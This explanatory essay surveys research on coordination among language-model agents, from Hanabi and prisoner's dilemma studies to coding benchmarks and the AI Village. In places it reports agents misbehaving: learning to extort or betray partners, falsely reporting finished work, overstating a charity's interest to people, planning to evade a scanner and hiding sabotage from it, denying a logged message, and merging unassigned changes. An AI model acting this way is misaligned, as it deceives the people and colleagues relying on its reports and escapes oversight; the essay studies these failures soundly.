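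Without such a document, a language model may assume an agreement that doesn't exist. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first player can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the other sees the animal. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean cat, GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each treated its own reading as the natural one. If a partner is equally likely to read the light either way, a guess based on it earns 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees a net 5.

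When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Instead it turned the light on for both animals, which gave its partner no information. Newer models are not consistently better. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

Agents can also settle on a convention during play. Two kitchens in Overcooked V2, a newer version of the cooking game, require this. In cross-play in these kitchens, the best of four earlier training methods scored 6 and 23, while programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 172 and 218. Chirra and colleagues found code in these programs for signalling an intended convention, detecting when the partner departed from it, and trying to establish another, an ability the Hanabi agent that keeps hinting "blue" lacks.

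### Measuring a convention directly

A low cross-play score shows that partners misunderstand each other, but not which hints they misunderstand. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, calculate how often Hanabi plays would fail if hints carried only their literal meaning, then subtract the actual failure rate. The difference was 26.2 percentage points for human players from an online community that teaches conventions. It rose from 1.6 to 21.7 points across five levels of agents trained to read progressively more into their partners' actions. Part of the difference may come from partners simply choosing to hint about playable cards.

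People differed most from the agents in their use of hints that point out one card but refer to another. For colour hints of this kind, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for the most advanced agents. Those agents scored higher despite their smaller gap, averaging 24.16 points per game while the people averaged 18.52.

Fukushima and Puphal also stopped the agents from playing cards in situations where conventions mattered most. Blocking one situation lowered the score only slightly more than blocking equally frequent plays at random, because some of the blocked plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking several at once lowered it by 1.84 points, more than the 0.77-point sum of the separate losses. An agent meeting a new partner may therefore have to learn a connected system of conventions, in which the meaning of one hint depends on when the partner would have used another.

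### Working out who the other player is

Hu and colleagues tried to solve the problem in Hanabi by training with many different partners, but this did not work. Chirra and colleagues add that it is unclear how to build a training population that covers the partners an agent will meet. Building one is much easier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player has only two moves in each round. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses this game to study agents that each try to maximise their own reward.

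In each of 100 rounds, both players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. Each earns 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other player loses 1. In a single round, defecting always earns more. Over many rounds, the best strategy depends on the other player. If the other player copies the agent's previous move, the agent earns 100 points by always cooperating and 2 by always defecting. If the other player always defects, the agent loses 100 points by always cooperating and earns 0 by always defecting.

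An agent played half its training games with another learning agent and half with a fixed strategy chosen at random. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent did not know which kind of player it faced.

The agent is a sequence model, here a small recurrent network that learns to predict the next move and reward from the history of the game. The main version trains as follows:

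1. The network learns to predict 200,000 games between random fixed strategies.
2. The agent plays new games. Before each move, it uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours the move with the higher predicted reward.
3. A fresh network learns from all the games so far, including 20,000 new ones. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for 30 phases.

The rule for choosing a move is

π(a | x) ∝ p(a | x) × exp(β × Q(x, a))

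Here x is the history of the game, p(a | x) is the network's prediction of its own next move, Q is the estimated future reward, and β sets how strongly that estimate affects the choice. A second version uses A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, and does not simulate future rounds.

As with the kitchen agents, the weights stay fixed during a game and only the hidden state changes. The history of a game with a player who always defects soon looks different from one with a player who returns cooperation. Weis and colleagues found that an agent trained only with fixed strategies moved quickly to the best response within a single game. Researchers call this in-context learning.

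### How openness to influence can lead to cooperation

An agent that adapts to the other player can also be influenced by that player. Suppose the other player uses a strategy that game theorists call extortion, cooperating 60% of the time after the agent cooperates and never after it defects. An agent that always cooperates earns 0.2 per round on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1), and one that always defects earns almost nothing. The agent's best response is to cooperate, even though the other player then earns 1.4 per round.

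Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to push the frozen one into cooperating on unfair terms. It earned about 0.9 per round in the main version and about 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.

Two extorters cannot both get such a deal. If both follow the 60% rule, each answers the other's defections with defection, so each does better by cooperating more. When one raises its rate of cooperation from 60% to 80%, the other's reward for steady cooperation rises from 0.2 to 0.6, giving it more reason to cooperate. When both reach 100%, each earns 1. This cooperation lasts only while each still answers defection with defection, because a player that cooperates unconditionally is open to extortion again. When the researchers paired two agents that had learned to extort, the agents became more cooperative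 within each game, and changes to their weights reinforced this from game to game.

Meulemans and colleagues had already proposed this route from extortion to cooperation, but with two kinds of agent. "Naive" learners changed their weights frequently, while "learning-aware" agents observed many games in a row and learned to steer the naive learners. Each of Weis and colleagues' agents plays both roles. It adapts to the other player during a game, and through slower changes to its weights, it learns to influence the other player's adaptation.

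In the full experiment, both versions learned to cooperate with other learning agents. The researchers then removed one ingredient at a time:

| Training | Outcome between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Learning agents and fixed strategies, identities hidden | Cooperation |
| Learning agents only | Mutual defection |
| Learning agents and fixed strategies, identities revealed | Mutual defection |

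When identities were revealed, the agent received either the exact probabilities of the other player's fixed strategy or a signal that the other player was a learner. Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on having to infer who the other player is. But revealing identities may affect cooperation for another reason. It also lets an agent learn separate ways of playing with learners and with fixed strategies, so any cooperative habits it picks up from fixed strategies no longer carry over to learners.

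The separate tests show that each step from adaptation to extortion to cooperation can happen. Early in training in the full experiment, agents tried to extort each other at the start of games, and cooperation then increased, as the explanation predicts. But some pairs of A2C agents that began as extorters moved towards cooperation and later fell back into mutual defection.

Influence can also remain one-sided. In one repeated game in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language-model agent that learned to steer its opponent's learning earned 2.98 per step, while limiting the opponent to 1.01. The blog post *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* argues that agents with similar power over each other tend to cooperate, while unequal power can lead to exploitation. The post cites an experiment by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, who trained agents on simulated people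 and then tested them with real ones. An agent that maximised its own reward learned to build trust and then betray it, while one trained for fairness steered people towards equal outcomes.

### Predicting a response without knowing what the other wants

Weis and colleagues' agents learn to predict the other player's next move, including how it will respond to their own moves. Their training does not require them to represent the other player's goals, and the fixed strategies have no goals to represent. If cooperating now makes the other player cooperate later, an agent can benefit from that without representing why this happens.

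A player's reason for cooperating would matter if the rewards changed, as would the reason for chasing the hare in Stag Hunt. If a single defection earned 50 points instead of 2, a player that cooperates only to avoid retaliation would have good reason to defect, while one that values both players' rewards might not.

Self-interest also limits what the experiment shows about teams. Players' interests conflict in the prisoner's dilemma, though the moves are easy to understand, whereas Hanabi players receive the same score and fail because they misunderstand each other's hints. Neither Hanabi player can gain by extorting the other, and pressure that makes selfish agents cooperate would not help a player learn what its partner means by "blue".

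## Coding agents with wrong expectations of their partners

Unlike Hanabi players, who can only hint at what they mean, coding agents can write out their plans in ordinary English, down to the line numbers, but their joint work still often fails. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons in 652 programming tasks. The most common was that an agent read its partner's plan and then worked as if the plan did not exist.

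### Two features for one program

Each task starts from a real open-source program. Two agents each receive a description of one feature to add, and neither sees the other's description. They work on separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. A message appears in the partner's context at the partner's next step. Each agent can take up to 100 actions.

The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, but they overlap. In 77.3% of the tasks, the researchers' own solutions to the two features conflict. The researchers also wrote a joint solution for every group of features, which proves the features can work together.

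When both agents have finished, the benchmark merges their changes with Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Git reports a conflict if the agents have changed the same block of lines in different ways. The benchmark then tries keeping both versions, and after that uses a small language model that the researchers trained to resolve trivial conflicts. It runs both features' tests on the merged program, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes. For comparison, a single agent receives both descriptions and writes both features.

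| Model | One agent, both features | Pair without messages | Pair with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude agents succeeded in about a quarter of the tasks, a little over half as often as one agent working alone. On a set of 46 easier tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

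A lack of coding skill does not explain the gap. In the October 2026 conference version of their paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of agents using the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could write its own feature alone. Under the same constraints, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks and agents solved three, so splitting the work does not by itself make the tasks too hard.

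### What the messages achieved

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but the table shows almost no benefit, partly because of how the benchmark merges code. With Git's ordinary merge alone, messages raised the success rate of GPT-5 pairs from 13.9% to 20.4%. After the two repair steps, pairs with and without messages both succeeded 27.9% of the time. Messages prevented conflicts that the benchmark would have repaired anyway, so a team without such repairs would probably benefit more from messages.

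Pairs of agents that sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names.

But agents that agree on where to edit can still disagree about what the code should do. In one task, two agents extended a function in Jinja, a tool for generating web pages, that sorts items into groups. The first agent had to add a setting for whether "CA" and "ca" count as different groups, and the second had to add a setting for reversing the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines to edit. The first agent mentioned that its setting should be off by default. To avoid a conflict, the second agent added both settings to its own copy, but it reported that the first agent's setting was on by default. Neither agent noticed the contradiction,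 and the task failed.

### Knowing the plan and acting on a different one

Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectation | 42% | An agent clearly said what it was doing, and its partner acted as if that work was not happening |
| Broken commitment | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised |
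| Poor communication | 26% | Agents left out information or did not answer questions |

A broken commitment also leaves the partner with a false belief. For example, one agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner was wrong about the code because it believed the false report. In cases of wrong expectations, by contrast, the partner receives correct information but does not use it.

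In another task, agent A had to add a pattern for recognising GUIDs, a kind of identifier, and agent B had to add a pattern for a different kind of code. A told B that its pattern included the curly braces around a GUID. It also warned that adding the section heading and the GUID pattern to B's own copy "WILL create a merge conflict". B replied that it would add "the COMPLETE section", with the heading and both patterns, but it left the braces out of A's pattern. The merged program kept B's version, and the tests for A's feature failed.

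Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes B as disregarding the warning, which a human colleague would be unlikely to do because it would damage trust. But B may have been trying to help. Git accepts an identical change from both sides without a conflict, so copying a partner's lines exactly is a reasonable way to avoid one. B may have thought it was doing this but been wrong about what A had written. An agent that sees only its overwritten code has even less evidence of its partner's intentions. In an Anthropic experiment, agents with conflicting orders quickly took such interference for sabotage.

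The shares in the table are rough because they come from only 50 cases. The true share of wrong expectations could plausibly be from 29% to 56%. The researchers also inferred what agents expected from their messages and code, whereas Sivakumaran and colleagues questioned agents about their partners during the work in Overcooked. Some agents may have understood their partner but misjudged Git. For example, one agent rewrote a section of code next to its partner's additions and predicted that the merge "should combine our changes cleanly". Git reported no conflict, but the partner's functions were gone. The conference version of the paper puts broken commitments and wrong expectations in one category and adds another for trouble with version control tools like Git.

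### How some pairs succeeded

Khatua and colleagues found three habits in the successful attempts that were mostly absent from the failures. Some pairs of agents divided the roles and both confirmed the division, so neither relied on an announcement the other might have missed. Some assigned each agent exact ranges of lines. Others negotiated by having one agent describe two complete plans, including what each agent would do, and the other choose one.

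All these habits reduce what an agent has to predict. An agent that has agreed to stay out of lines 72 to 81 does not need to know what its partner will write there, though the Jinja agents show that it may still need to know what the code will do. The researchers describe these habits as rare. They found them by looking at successes, so the habits' effect on the success rate is unknown.

### Newer models and a look at the partner's code

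Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents fail to update their expectations of a partner because they learned in training to distrust claims they cannot check. When partners work on separate copies of the code, an agent can check almost nothing its partner says. If this is the main problem, letting partners see each other's code should help.

The benchmark's developers tried this with GPT-5.5. In results from May 2026, CooperBench (2026) compared a single agent with two equal partners who could fetch each other's code through Git, and with a team in which one agent led and the two shared written notes. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, later found that 183 of the 652 tasks had faulty or ambiguous requirements. One test, for example, accepted only the error message "Editing failed", which the task description did not mention. They recalculated the scores without these tasks:

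| GPT-5.5 agents | All 652 tasks | Without the 183 faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| Two equal partners with shared code | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| Leader and member with shared notes | 61.8% | 74.4% |

Equal partners still did worse than a single agent, but by five to seven percentage points, compared with 20 for GPT-5. The newer model and the shared code may both have helped narrow the gap. The gap is not smaller for every newer model. Du and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 26 of 47 tasks alone but only 13 as a pair. None of these runs used the strongest models of late 2026.

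Seeing the partner's code also created a problem. In 32% of the GPT-5.5 pairs, both agents submitted identical changes. CooperBench explains that both had fetched each other's work and settled on one feature's solution, which lost the other feature. If that happened in all of these pairs, many of the other pairs must have passed for an unusual reason. Only 13% of pairs merged two different sets of changes cleanly, yet 51% passed, so in at least 38% of pairs one agent's changes must have contained both features. Sharing code seems to have helped partly by letting one agent complete both features.

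The team with a leader did better because the leader combined the two features and tested the result. The leader could read the member's finished code instead of having to predict it. The written notes also helped, since removing them lowered successes from 31 to 15 on a sample of about 50 tasks.

### Replacing an expectation with a test

An agent can also leave its partner a test. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), GPT-5.5 agents took turns, and the second started from the first one's finished code. On 14 pairs of closely connected features, the team succeeded five times. In the most common team failure, the second agent broke the first agent's feature without noticing.

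The researchers then had the first agent write a small program that checked its feature, and required the second agent to keep that check passing. The two agents now succeeded eight times, and all three new successes were cases where the first feature had previously broken. On 14 other pairs where this kind of failure had not occurred, successes fell from nine to eight. These are single runs on very few tasks, but the gain appeared where the explanation predicts it. A failing check shows the second agent that it has misunderstood its partner's feature while it can still fix the code.

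In the same report, agents that worked in parallel succeeded twice on the first 14 pairs, or three times with checks, while a single agent succeeded five times.

### Puzzles with the facts split in two

Programming mixes the difficulty of coordinating with the difficulty of the work. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, used 32 kinds of puzzle that one agent can usually solve, such as finding a path or satisfying a list of constraints. They gave each of two agents half of the facts and let them talk for up to 50 exchanges. The "tax" is the difference between two average scores:

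tax = score of one agent with all the facts − score of two agents with half each

If a model scores 0.8 alone and 0.4 as a pair, the tax is 0.4, or half its solo score. The weakest of the 11 models lost about half their solo scores. Stronger models lost less, and two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.93 out of 1. The loss was largest on spatial puzzles, because partners could number the same grid from different corners.

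Failed conversations typically went wrong in several of these ways at once:

- An agent stated a fact that neither had received.
- Neither agent asked the other for a specific missing fact.
- They did not put both halves together before deciding.
- One agent accepted the other's answer without working it out again.

The first two faults differ from the wrong expectations in the coding tasks. An agent that invents a fact about its partner's half of the puzzle is wrong because it never asked, whereas agent B in the GUID task had already been told. This may be why instructions helped more with the puzzles. Adding one for each of the four faults recovered 38% of the tax (± 14 percentage points), while better prompts brought only small gains in the coding tasks. A partner's code also keeps changing, unlike the missing puzzle facts.

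A capable partner made up for some of a weaker one's faults. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.87, and two copies of the small GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.35. A mixed pair averaged 0.73, above the midpoint of 0.61 between those two scores.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a harder test with newer models. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent also knew facts the others didn't. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

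### Swarms that build a game

In another experiment in the August 2026 report, Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy browser game. The agents had a forum and a shared code repository. The researchers tracked how many of the agents' pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) were merged.

They also measured code sharing, the proportion of an agent's files written by other agents, giving more weight to files the agent had mostly written itself. For example, if an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and other agents wrote the rest, its score is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%.

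| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large swarms | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview | Most | Very low |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both left most of them unfinished. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by keeping to their own files. An agent that never touches its partners' files hardly needs to model those partners, so a high merge rate alone is weak evidence that agents understand one another. Sonnet 5 is more promising because its agents changed the same files and still got their work merged. But all the swarms' games were bad, and assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

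In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same moment, and 18 of them named their separate line of work "mvp-game-loop". An agent could have predicted what most of its partners would do by assuming they would make the same choice it was about to make, and the useful response would have been to choose something else. Mu and colleagues' identical agents had the same trouble in games where partners had to choose differently.

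### Less checking in a group

An agent can also fail its partners by leaving a problem for someone else. People tend to do less when others could act, which social psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. Darley and Latané studied it in bystanders in the 1960s. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports the same tendency in teams of agents that had each been trained to behave safely. On software and consulting tasks, the teams acted less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference arose because agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

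These findings show reduced effort, but they don't establish that the agents had mistaken beliefs about their partners. Suppose three agents prepare a software release and none of them checks for security flaws. Each may expect another to do it, in which case all three have a wrong model of their partners. Or each may give the check less weight because responsibility is shared, without expecting anything of the others. Asking each agent beforehand who will do the check would help separate these explanations.

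Teams became safer when one agent was named safety lead or when a coordinator published a safety specification. These results fit both explanations. Naming a lead, for example, corrects the belief that someone else is checking and also makes one agent clearly responsible. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. This is slight evidence against a simple misunderstanding, since a chat could clear that up, but agents can also discuss a plan at length and still not act on it, as the coding pairs did.

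### Partners who have only just met

All of these collaborations are short. The GPT-5.5 pairs with shared code typically finished in under four minutes, the puzzles ended after at most 50 exchanges, and even the swarms worked for only half a day. An agent in a coding pair starts with no record of its partner's past behavior and has no later task where it can use what it learns. Agent A could not have known that agent B tends to copy other agents' code, and it had no second chance to ask for B's version before the merge.

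Longer collaboration could reduce wrong expectations or make them worse. An agent that remembers several broken promises might start asking for proof. But it might also keep distrusting a partner whose developers have since replaced its model, or build months of work on an early misunderstanding. Testing this requires agents that keep memories between sessions.

Du and colleagues offer some evidence that a team can learn from repeated problems. When a problem recurs, agents in their system, Relic, can propose a working rule, such as requiring a review before anyone changes code that others depend on. New agents on a new project passed 25.4% of the tests without inherited rules, 34.6% when they could read an earlier team's rules, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them. The rules apply to whoever holds a given role, so the new agents could benefit without knowing anything about their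 particular partners.

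## Months of shared work in the AI Village

Each coding pair in CooperBench worked together on only one task. In the AI Village, language-model agents have shared a group chat since April 2025 and keep notes from week to week, so an agent can still act on an opinion it formed of a colleague long before.

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, runs the Village in public. Kozobarich, who followed it as an outside observer, describes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* how it grew from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight. The organisers set the group a goal, usually for one to three weeks. The first was to choose a charity and raise money for it, and the agents raised $1,984 in 38 days, according to AI Digest. Later groups ran competing merchandise shops, held debates in teams they picked themselves, and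 tried to reduce global poverty.

Each agent has its own computer, email address and account for sharing code. It normally learns about its colleagues from their chat messages and shared files, and it doesn't see their private reasoning.

Kozobarich compares the Village to a field site, and evidence from it has the weaknesses of fieldwork. There is no second Village without memory files to compare it with. Three of the first four agents had left by the end of the first month, and in late November 2026 the list of past and present agents in AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* had 62 entries. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that agents from late 2025 did far better than those from early 2025, so any improvement in teamwork over the months may come from newer models rather than familiarity. People who write about the Village also pick strange or funny incidents,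 which show what can happen between agents with long memories but not how often it does.

### From forty actions to a memory file

An agent begins each session with a prompt. According to the FAQ on the AI Village blog, the prompt contains a description of the Village and its tools, the agent's memory file, recent chat messages, and the agent's own latest actions and thoughts. The agent chooses one action, such as a click or a message, sees the result and chooses the next. After 40 actions, the software encourages the agent to consolidate its memory. The agent writes down what it wants to keep, the software appends this to the memory file, and a new session starts.

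When the file gets too long, the agent has to rewrite it. In AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to cut its file to about 4,000 characters and learned that a rewrite must have at least 7,500 characters. This minimum stops an agent from deleting nearly everything, but the agent still decides what to delete.

An agent can therefore lose a doubt at two points, when it chooses what to note and when it shortens the file. Suppose it notes that a colleague missed a deadline, perhaps because its browser crashed. If a later rewrite keeps only "misses deadlines", the file describes a single event, which may have had an excuse, as a trait. Kozobarich explains that agents often catch such mistakes during a session by checking their action logs. After several summaries, only the conclusion is left, and the agent treats it as fact. DeepSeek-V3.2 said of itself, "I will act as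 though the compression is lossless", meaning as though the summary had left nothing out.

Agents can also exaggerate an opinion as they save it to memory and reuse it. While working on global poverty, the agents offered charities a web page that checks who is eligible for benefits. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents treated the reply as proof of interest and saved a note in memory to mention it in every later message. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the page to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

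Writing down a rule or a note about a colleague doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. Claude Opus 4.7 sent colleagues the same feedback twice even though its memory file had a rule against this, and it concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 then wrote a script that blocks duplicate messages.

### The rules of the sabotage game

From 5 to 13 March 2026, the agents built a role-playing game for web browsers while some of them tried to sabotage it. AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) gives the organisers' instructions. Each morning, every agent privately rolled a six-sided die. An agent that rolled a 1 was a saboteur for the day and had to slip references to eggs into the game without being caught. The rest were villagers, who had to build the game and keep those references out. A reference counted only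 if the organiser could recognise it as an egg.

Any agent could propose a meeting, which began once three others agreed. The group had five minutes to discuss its suspicions and vote, and it could meet up to four times a day. An agent that was voted out left the game until the next morning without revealing its role. Shortly before the end of each day, all the agents revealed their roles, and the saboteurs listed their eggs.

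Twelve agents took part, so an average day had two saboteurs, and about one day in nine would have none. Each morning's new roll made the previous day's evidence about roles worthless, so an agent had reason to start each day by giving every colleague a 17% chance of being a saboteur.

A die roll assigned each agent's role, but agents responded to their roles differently. Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that GPT-5.1 planned to write the team's egg scanner in a way that would let it get past the scanner later, but then backed out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to sabotage anything the first time it rolled a 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 announced its plan in the group chat.

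Two eggs went undetected to the end. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hid a phoenix, a mythical bird, among 15 new enemies. Claude Opus 4.6 had seen the scanner catch all six of its earlier, word-based eggs, so it used styling code to draw an egg-shaped outline that contained no suspicious words. Opus also made 13 legitimate changes that day. This account of the two eggs comes from a summary that Sonnet 4.5, one of the players, wrote for AI Digest, which warns that the summary may contain errors.

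### A hidden message in the indentation

On the first day, technical problems kept GPT-5 quiet, which made the others wary. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 examined GPT-5's unevenly indented script, converted the indentation into the letters EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, and presented them as a possible secret signature. The others voted GPT-5 out unanimously. GPT-5 apologised, though it was never a saboteur during the game.

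DeepSeek had three pieces of information: a colleague's silence the day before, a badly formatted file, and the fact that some agents might be saboteurs. The silence concerned a role that the new roll had already replaced. The 14-letter string from the file was hardly evidence either, because "EGG" would appear somewhere in it about 90% of the time if a coin toss decided each letter. Even if a saboteur's file were certain to contain "EGG", finding it should have raised the probability that GPT-5 was a saboteur only from 17% to 18%. Such a signature also wouldn't have helped a saboteur much, because the organiser was unlikely to recognise uneven spacing as an egg.

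The other agents could have opened the same file, but they also had DeepSeek's confident explanation of it. Kozobarich notes that in the Village, agreement among several agents tends to count as evidence in itself. But a unanimous vote is weak confirmation when all the voters rely on one agent's reading.

Tekofsky adds that clumsiness can look like sabotage to more capable agents. The two saboteurs who succeeded had done plenty of useful work that day, while GPT-5 was having trouble. The agents may have judged each other's intentions by the quality of their work, though so few cases can only suggest this.

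Agents soon corrected some false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro declared "CONFIRMED SABOTAGE" over a set of changes that appeared to do serious damage, and closed it. According to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the agent admitted the next morning that the display of the changes had been misleading, and took on restoring them. The agent could inspect this evidence again, and the evidence concerned the code rather than a colleague's character.

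### A confession and its denial

On another occasion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it had rolled a 1 while posting a routine progress report. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out, but Sonnet denied having revealed anything. Opus 4.6 then produced the timestamped chat log, and Sonnet replied that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat.

The logged message was strong evidence that Sonnet intended sabotage, since a villager has little reason to announce that it is a saboteur. Sonnet's denial should have changed very little, because guilty and innocent agents alike would deny the charge. But some agents looked for the message and could not find it, and Opus 4.5 apologised for "amplifying unverified information". By the end of the day, the group had stopped relying on the message and lost confidence in its own records.

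Opus 4.5 had seen the message and Opus 4.6 had retrieved it, but an agent whose prompt held only more recent messages would not have seen it. That gap is no evidence that Sonnet never sent the message. Sonnet had been told to record its role in its memory file and to hide it from the others, so its denial may have been a deliberate lie that the rules allowed. But if the message had dropped out of Sonnet's context while the role was still in its memory file, Sonnet may have believed its own explanation. Neither the other agents nor a reader of the chat could tell which of these happened.

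Kozobarich compares the incident with an experiment in which agents discussed checkable facts with other agents that argued for false versions of them. The agents later adopted the false claims as memories. In the Village, one confident denial led an agent to withdraw a correct observation.

### A technical fault recorded as a lie

Two of the Village's agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. One of them, called Claude Code, used software based on Anthropic's coding tool of the same name. During the game, Claude Code had a technical failure, and the others voted it out. The next day, an administrator told them the failure had been real. They acknowledged this but decided their vote should stand. One agent later described the incident in its memory file as Claude Code "falsely claiming platform issues".

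At the time of the vote, the agents knew that Claude Code was not working normally, but not why. A real fault and a pretended one would have looked much the same to them, just as inability and unwillingness look much the same in a record of failures. The administrator's explanation should have settled whether the fault was real, because the administrator could see the system that had failed. Under the rules, Claude Code's exclusion ended that day, so by the time of the explanation the agents could correct only their judgement of it.

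The note denied a fault that had occurred, and the word "falsely" made a breakdown look like dishonesty. A later session would start with those words in the prompt, while the administrator's message would eventually drop out of the recent chat. "Voted out after a fault, which an administrator confirmed" would have been accurate and hardly longer. Kozobarich doesn't describe a later decision based on the note, so the case shows how a false judgement entered an agent's memory but not whether it did any harm.

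Permanently labeling a colleague a deceiver was particularly unsuitable in this game, because the same agent could be a saboteur one day and a villager another. AI Digest reports that Claude Code played saboteur once and hid a cockatrice, an egg-laying monster, in the game. It then removed the monster and added its name to the list of banned words. On another day, Claude Code recorded in its memory file that it had rolled a 2 and was a villager.

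Some agents did the same with people. Kozobarich describes how these agents spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated. When humans told them it did not exist, they took the correction for gaslighting because their logs showed the search, even though an accurate record of searching is not evidence that the document existed.

The loop can also preserve a correction. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* recounts how the organisers asked the other agents to help Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come to believe that a hostile intelligence was interfering with its computer. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 urged Gemini not to dismantle its firewall, Sonnet 4.6 told Gemini it was imagining the enemy, and Claude Opus 4.8 asked the others to stop crowding it. After nine minutes, Gemini agreed that its system was working. The correction was in its memory file at the end of the day and was still there a week later.

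This may have gone better because Gemini itself wrote the correction into the file it would read, and because its colleagues assumed it was mistaken, not malicious. They also had no reason to suspect it of hiding a role, as they might in a game. Gemini's work did not improve afterwards, however, and it blamed bugs instead of an enemy for its own misclicks. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* reports that it went back to blaming hostile tools before checking.

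### What agents note about colleagues, and who gets the work

Many of the agents' notes about colleagues concern jobs and permissions. In November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro called Claude Opus 4.8 "my publisher" in its memory file. Gemini wrote novels quickly but had trouble with its computer, so it pasted chapters into the chat, and Claude laid them out, fixed the titles and caught inconsistencies in the plot. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.8* describes Claude as the Village's quality inspector, who checks whether what other agents have announced actually exists.

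Failures also changed what agents were allowed to do on their own. On 11 November, the agents began a census of the world's AI agents. Gemini submitted four changes in a row that failed in public and held up the team. The project's leaders then required Gemini to review its work with another agent, Gemini 4 Argon, and Gemini recorded this in its memory file. Despite this record, Gemini later merged changes that nobody had assigned to it, and GPT-6 Astra had to tell it several times to stop.

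By 24 November, the memory file in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 5* named Claude Fable 5.2 as the only leader and listed five agents that were allowed to merge changes into the main version. The file in AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) included a rule that the agent must not merge its own changes without the leader's permission. Such notes affect who gets which task, but they record only the decision and not the reasons for it. An agent reading them can't tell whether a colleague is off the list because it made mistakes, works on something else, or joined late.

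An agent can gain influence without being reliable, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did. In January 2026, the agents voted for a leader. Three of them tied with nine approvals each, and DeepSeek won the run-off with seven votes, while the other two received one and zero. Its later profile describes it as useful on small, well-defined tasks but quick to report progress it had not made, and other agents' checks usually exposed the errors. Yet in AI Digest's counts for one of the Village's chat rooms, DeepSeek gave the others more work than any other agent did, about one more assignment per hour than it received. It also wrote the most messages, so its influence may have come more from how much it wrote than from how accurate it was.

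An agent that agrees to nearly every request also tells its colleagues almost nothing about what it can do or would rather not do. When others asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to do something, it agreed 96% of the time and followed through 88% of the time, over 450 requests. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 97% and 90%, over 332 requests. Success rates for each type of task, like those in CADMAS-CTX, would be more informative, but the notes contain few such numbers. Nobody has run the same goals without the notes, so it is unknown whether the notes improve the work.

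### Cooperation when agents remember more

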